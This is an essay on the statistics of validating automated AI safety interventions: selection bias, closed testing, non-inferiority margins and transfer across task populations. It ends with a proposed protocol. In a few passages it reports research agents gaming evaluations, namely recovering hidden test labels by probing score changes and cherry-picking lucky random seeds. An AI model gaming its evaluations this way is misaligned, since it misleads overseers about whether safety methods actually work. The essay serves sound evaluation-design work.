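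Using the hidden benchmark to choose among three methods makes the winner's score on it selection data too. If the three were equally good and their errors independent, that score would be about 3 points too high on average for a benchmark with 200 pass-or-fail tasks. Chen and colleagues recognize this and call the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. For their main result on the hidden benchmark, they instead use the method at the top of the leaderboard, which was chosen without it. That method beat the untrained model in all ten failures.

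If all ten methods were useless and the ten comparisons independent, all ten would beat the baseline about one time in 1,000. The result is therefore good evidence that the search as a whole finds methods that carry over to unseen tasks, but it doesn't show that all ten work. Closed testing gives a lower bound on how many do. If the methods for some set of k failures were useless, all k would beat the baseline with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.016 for six failures and 0.031 for five. At an alpha of 0.025, we can therefore reject every set of six or more but no set of five. This means at least five of the ten methods work, though the count alone doesn't identify which ones. A claim about a particular failure, such as sycophancy, needs its own p-value. Ten separate claims would also need a correction for multiple testing, and under Holm's procedure the strongest result would have to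 reach a z of 2.81.

Petri is the real second stage, because Chen and colleagues did not use it to select anything in the main experiments. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better on it than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, and the same was true of the larger models. For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method.

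| Model | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chosen method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The chosen deception method scored 5.65, with a 95% margin of 0.61. If the untrained model's audits were about as variable, the improvement has a z of about 4, which would remain significant after correcting for ten failures. But the method in the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, at 5.42 with a margin of 0.64. The bottom method made the model significantly more deceptive under audit, despite its positive leaderboard score. The leaderboard seems to separate bad methods from decent ones well but rank the decent ones poorly, at least for these two failures. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the returns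 from higher leaderboard scores flatten or just grow slowly.

Another experiment, which required agents to propose more novel methods, supports the same conclusion. The best sycophancy method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks instead of 23%, but it did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the novel method tied on the benchmarks and was far safer under Petri. A developer choosing among the leaders on a leaderboard like this one loses little by taking the candidate with the fewest side effects instead of the one with the top score.

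Each failure had only one instruction telling the auditor what kind of scenario to invent, so the intervals don't cover results under a different instruction. On the larger models, the hidden benchmark used new training runs but the same tasks, so any luck in the tasks used to choose the method could carry over to the benchmark results.

Petri also stops being a test when the agents optimize their Petri scores. In two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the leaderboard used Petri, and the average score over ten kinds of harm fell from 6.20 to 4.92 and from 6.54 to 4.30, respectively. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, while the released model closed 72%. These are all first-stage results, so a claim based on them would need a fresh evaluation.

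### Safer without becoming less useful

A developer rarely wants to claim only that a model became safer, since a model that refuses everything is safe. Chen and colleagues rejected any method whose 95% interval on a test of knowledge, math or instruction following fell entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this gate misses losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on instruction following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues say plainly that the gate rules out a collapse and doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. (In the web version, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve it.)

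Part of the problem comes from comparing two intervals. Two equally wide 95% intervals separate only when the difference is about 1.4 times what an ordinary test at the same level requires. A direct test of the difference would have detected losses of about 8 to 9 points, so it would probably have flagged those five methods. All ten scores also fell, which would happen only about one time in 216 if none of the methods affected instruction following, even allowing for the five baselines that the ten comparisons share.

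A more sensitive test would help, but failing to find a loss still wouldn't show that there is none. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) presents tests that look for evidence of harm and can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. But *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) says that "Detection is not certification", since a small evaluation will fail to find a loss whether or not there is one.

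A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin m, the largest loss they would accept, and the null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least m. They reject it if

estimated loss + 1.96 × standard error < m

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive and setting it before seeing the data. Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of questions and the candidate causes no net loss. By the paired formula given earlier, 200 questions give a 90% chance of ruling out a 7.2-point loss, and the same chance of ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 2,600. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used such a test to examine whether training against a flawed automatic checker reduces a model's programming ability, and fixed its margin at 1.5 points before collecting any pilot data.

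The claim "safer and not less capable" requires both tests to succeed, so each can use the full alpha of 0.025. The p-value for the whole claim is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

The two week-long runs used a gate that rejected models that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model did. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap but failed this gate, and the best one that passed closed 22%. Both runs' winners barely passed. The 32-billion winner scored 1.047 on over-refusal with an interval starting at 1.024, exactly the limit, and the 72-billion winner's interval started 0.001 below its limit. A search that tests hundreds of candidates against a gate like this tends to select those whose refusals were underestimated by chance, so the developer should measure refusals again on fresh requests, using a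 margin.

### Why success on one population doesn't transfer

An earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, shows that a search's results can carry over unevenly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model only matches its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work.

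The agents could submit as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues describe their test set as essentially a validation set. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

The researchers then moved two of the best methods to new data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

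| Method | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat | 0.75 | Worse than before |

Even these results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned settings on the new datasets. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they used the method poorly, and one inconclusive trial doesn't show that it fails in that setting.

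Fresh data can't solve this problem. Let θ(M, D) be a method's average improvement on model M over tasks drawn from population D. A valid test on fresh tasks from D limits the chance of claiming that θ(M, D) is positive when it isn't. That guarantee doesn't cover θ(M, D′), the average improvement over a different population D′. With a million chat examples, the developer would know the chat result almost exactly but would have no more statistical evidence about coding than before. They may have good reasons to expect transfer, such as an understanding of why the method works, but those reasons come from outside the test.

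Success on one hidden benchmark may also fail to carry over to others. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one, but −12% and 2% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. A harder test set won't necessarily expose a shortcut either. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting quirks of the math and coding data, such as always picking the most common answer, still worked on test questions from a different source or difficulty level.

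Later training can change the population too. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that instilling values partway through training helped under favorable conditions, but small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. The August study didn't test whether its own gains survive extensive further training.

The direct remedy is to sample from the population the claim covers. If the claim covers several populations, the developer can test each one, or treat the populations themselves as the units, as in the ten-out-of-ten count.

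### Has anyone used these tests on safety interventions?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used a closed combination test on an AI safety intervention, though several use parts of the approach.

The closest example is *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), which uses a closed test on fresh data. It compared 24 configurations, made by crossing six open-weight models with two system prompts and two sampling settings. It used 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, a score that at least 90% of its answers should reach. Each floor then had to pass an exact binomial test on 2,500 fresh prompts, with Holm's procedure applied across all 24, and the first 4,000 prompts didn't count as evidence. Over 500 repetitions, Holm's procedure certified 10.8 configurations on average and Bonferroni's 7.4, and the chosen configuration's floor was correct 96.4%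 of the time, against a target of 95%. The choice of outcome mattered a great deal, since the configuration with the best average score ranked only 18th by its worst answers. Shihab and colleagues stress that the method certifies the scores of a fixed panel of AI graders, not safety as people would judge it.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies Bonferroni's correction to candidate settings for a guardrail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses and tests, which shows that fixing an analysis in advance is practical in this field. Outside safety, *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) had no such plan. Its first benchmark gave a p-value of 0.109, so the researchers added a second benchmark and tested the pooled data. They worked out a correction afterward, giving each stage an alpha of 0.025. Their conclusions held up, but they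 could have chosen the split beforehand without losing anything.

### A proposed protocol for five candidates

The following protocol is a proposal, assembled from the trial methods and the AI studies above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Suppose a developer has two training methods, two filter settings and a new standing instruction, and wants to deploy one of them in a chat model. Before the first stage, they write down the claim that the chosen candidate gives fewer harmful answers than the baseline, without refusing meaningfully more harmless requests or becoming meaningfully less capable. They also name the model and the source of the tasks, which would ideally be real requests logged before anyone designed the candidates.

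Each candidate then has three null hypotheses: its harmful-answer rate is no lower than the baseline's, its refusal rate is at least 2 points higher, and its capability score is at least 2 points lower. The 2-point margins are a judgment about what users would notice. If only one candidate goes forward, each test again uses the full 0.025. The developer should test the hypotheses in the order given. If the candidate passes on harmful answers but fails on capability, the developer can still report the harmful-answer result without inflating the error rate.

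For a 90% chance that all three tests succeed, each needs about 96.5% power if they are independent, which gives these sizes when both models run on the same tasks:

| Outcome | Assumed results | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Only the baseline fails on 5%, only the candidate on 2% | 1,100 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Models disagree on 4%, no net change | 1,430 |
| Capability | Models disagree on 10%, no net change | 3,570 |

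Capability needs the most tasks, but software can usually mark them. People may have to grade only the 2,200 answers to the harmful requests.

The developer sets these tasks aside before the search starts, and the evaluator returns nothing about them until someone has named the winner. Hiding the test examples isn't enough if the evaluator still returns scores. In the April study, agents recovered correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

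A claim about a training method, rather than one checkpoint, also requires several new training runs besides the one that won the first stage. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety scores after trivial changes to the training setup. Five runs are too few for an exact sign-flip test because the smallest possible p-value would be 1/32, or 0.031. Six runs can reach 0.016, but only if all six improve.

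As with any test on fresh data, the developer can freely choose or even redesign the intervention, and can change the size of the second stage, until the first fresh result arrives. By then they must have fixed the hypotheses, margins, alpha, grading rules, test, and how to treat missing answers and suspected cheating. To allow a second attempt if the first fails, they can reserve some alpha for it, for example 0.020 for the first winner (critical z of 2.05) and 0.005 for a replacement on new tasks (critical z of 2.58).

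The right test depends on how the search went:

| Situation | Test |
|---|---|
| The first stage used a proxy, or its scores led to a redesign | Chosen candidate on fresh data at 0.025 |
| Two or more candidates go forward | Holm's procedure on fresh data, or a fixed order |
| The list never changed, the first stage measured every confirmatory outcome well, and new tasks are expensive | Closed combination test |
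| A script made the choice from a fixed list, and the claim must hold for that particular winner | Selective test, or fresh data |
| The search accepts many changes in a row, and the developer must vouch for each one | REUSE on a hidden set, then a fresh test of the final system |

The situation in the first row will probably be the most common. For a single outcome with five candidates, equal stages and Bonferroni's correction, a combination test does better than a test on fresh data alone only if the winner's first-stage z is above about 1.73. Guo and colleagues found that first-stage data help most when the selection rule is imperfect, so a combination test suits a noisy choice among good candidates.

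The joint claim makes it harder to combine the two stages. Each candidate's first-stage p-value is now the largest of its three, so one poorly measured outcome can make it large. If the first stage included only 200 capability questions, a candidate with no capability loss would average a z of 0.89 against the 2-point margin, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.19. Even if that were the smallest p-value of the five candidates, Bonferroni's correction would raise it to 0.93, and the candidate would need a second-stage z of about 4.2 instead of 1.96. Testing on fresh data alone is the better plan unless the developer can run a full capability test on all five candidates at the start.

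The last row applies when one hidden set is used repeatedly. *Regimes* (2026) describes an automated improvement loop that accepts changes only if they pass a held-out check, and acknowledges that using the same check for a chain of dependent decisions can raise the false-claim rate.

Anthropic's August search belongs in the first row, because its agents designed each method in response to earlier scores. It would need few changes to follow the protocol. The researchers already had a fresh test in Petri. Before the audit, they could declare an alpha for the ten failures and retrain each winner several times. They could also replace the capability gate with a non-inferiority test on a few thousand questions, run only on the ten winners.
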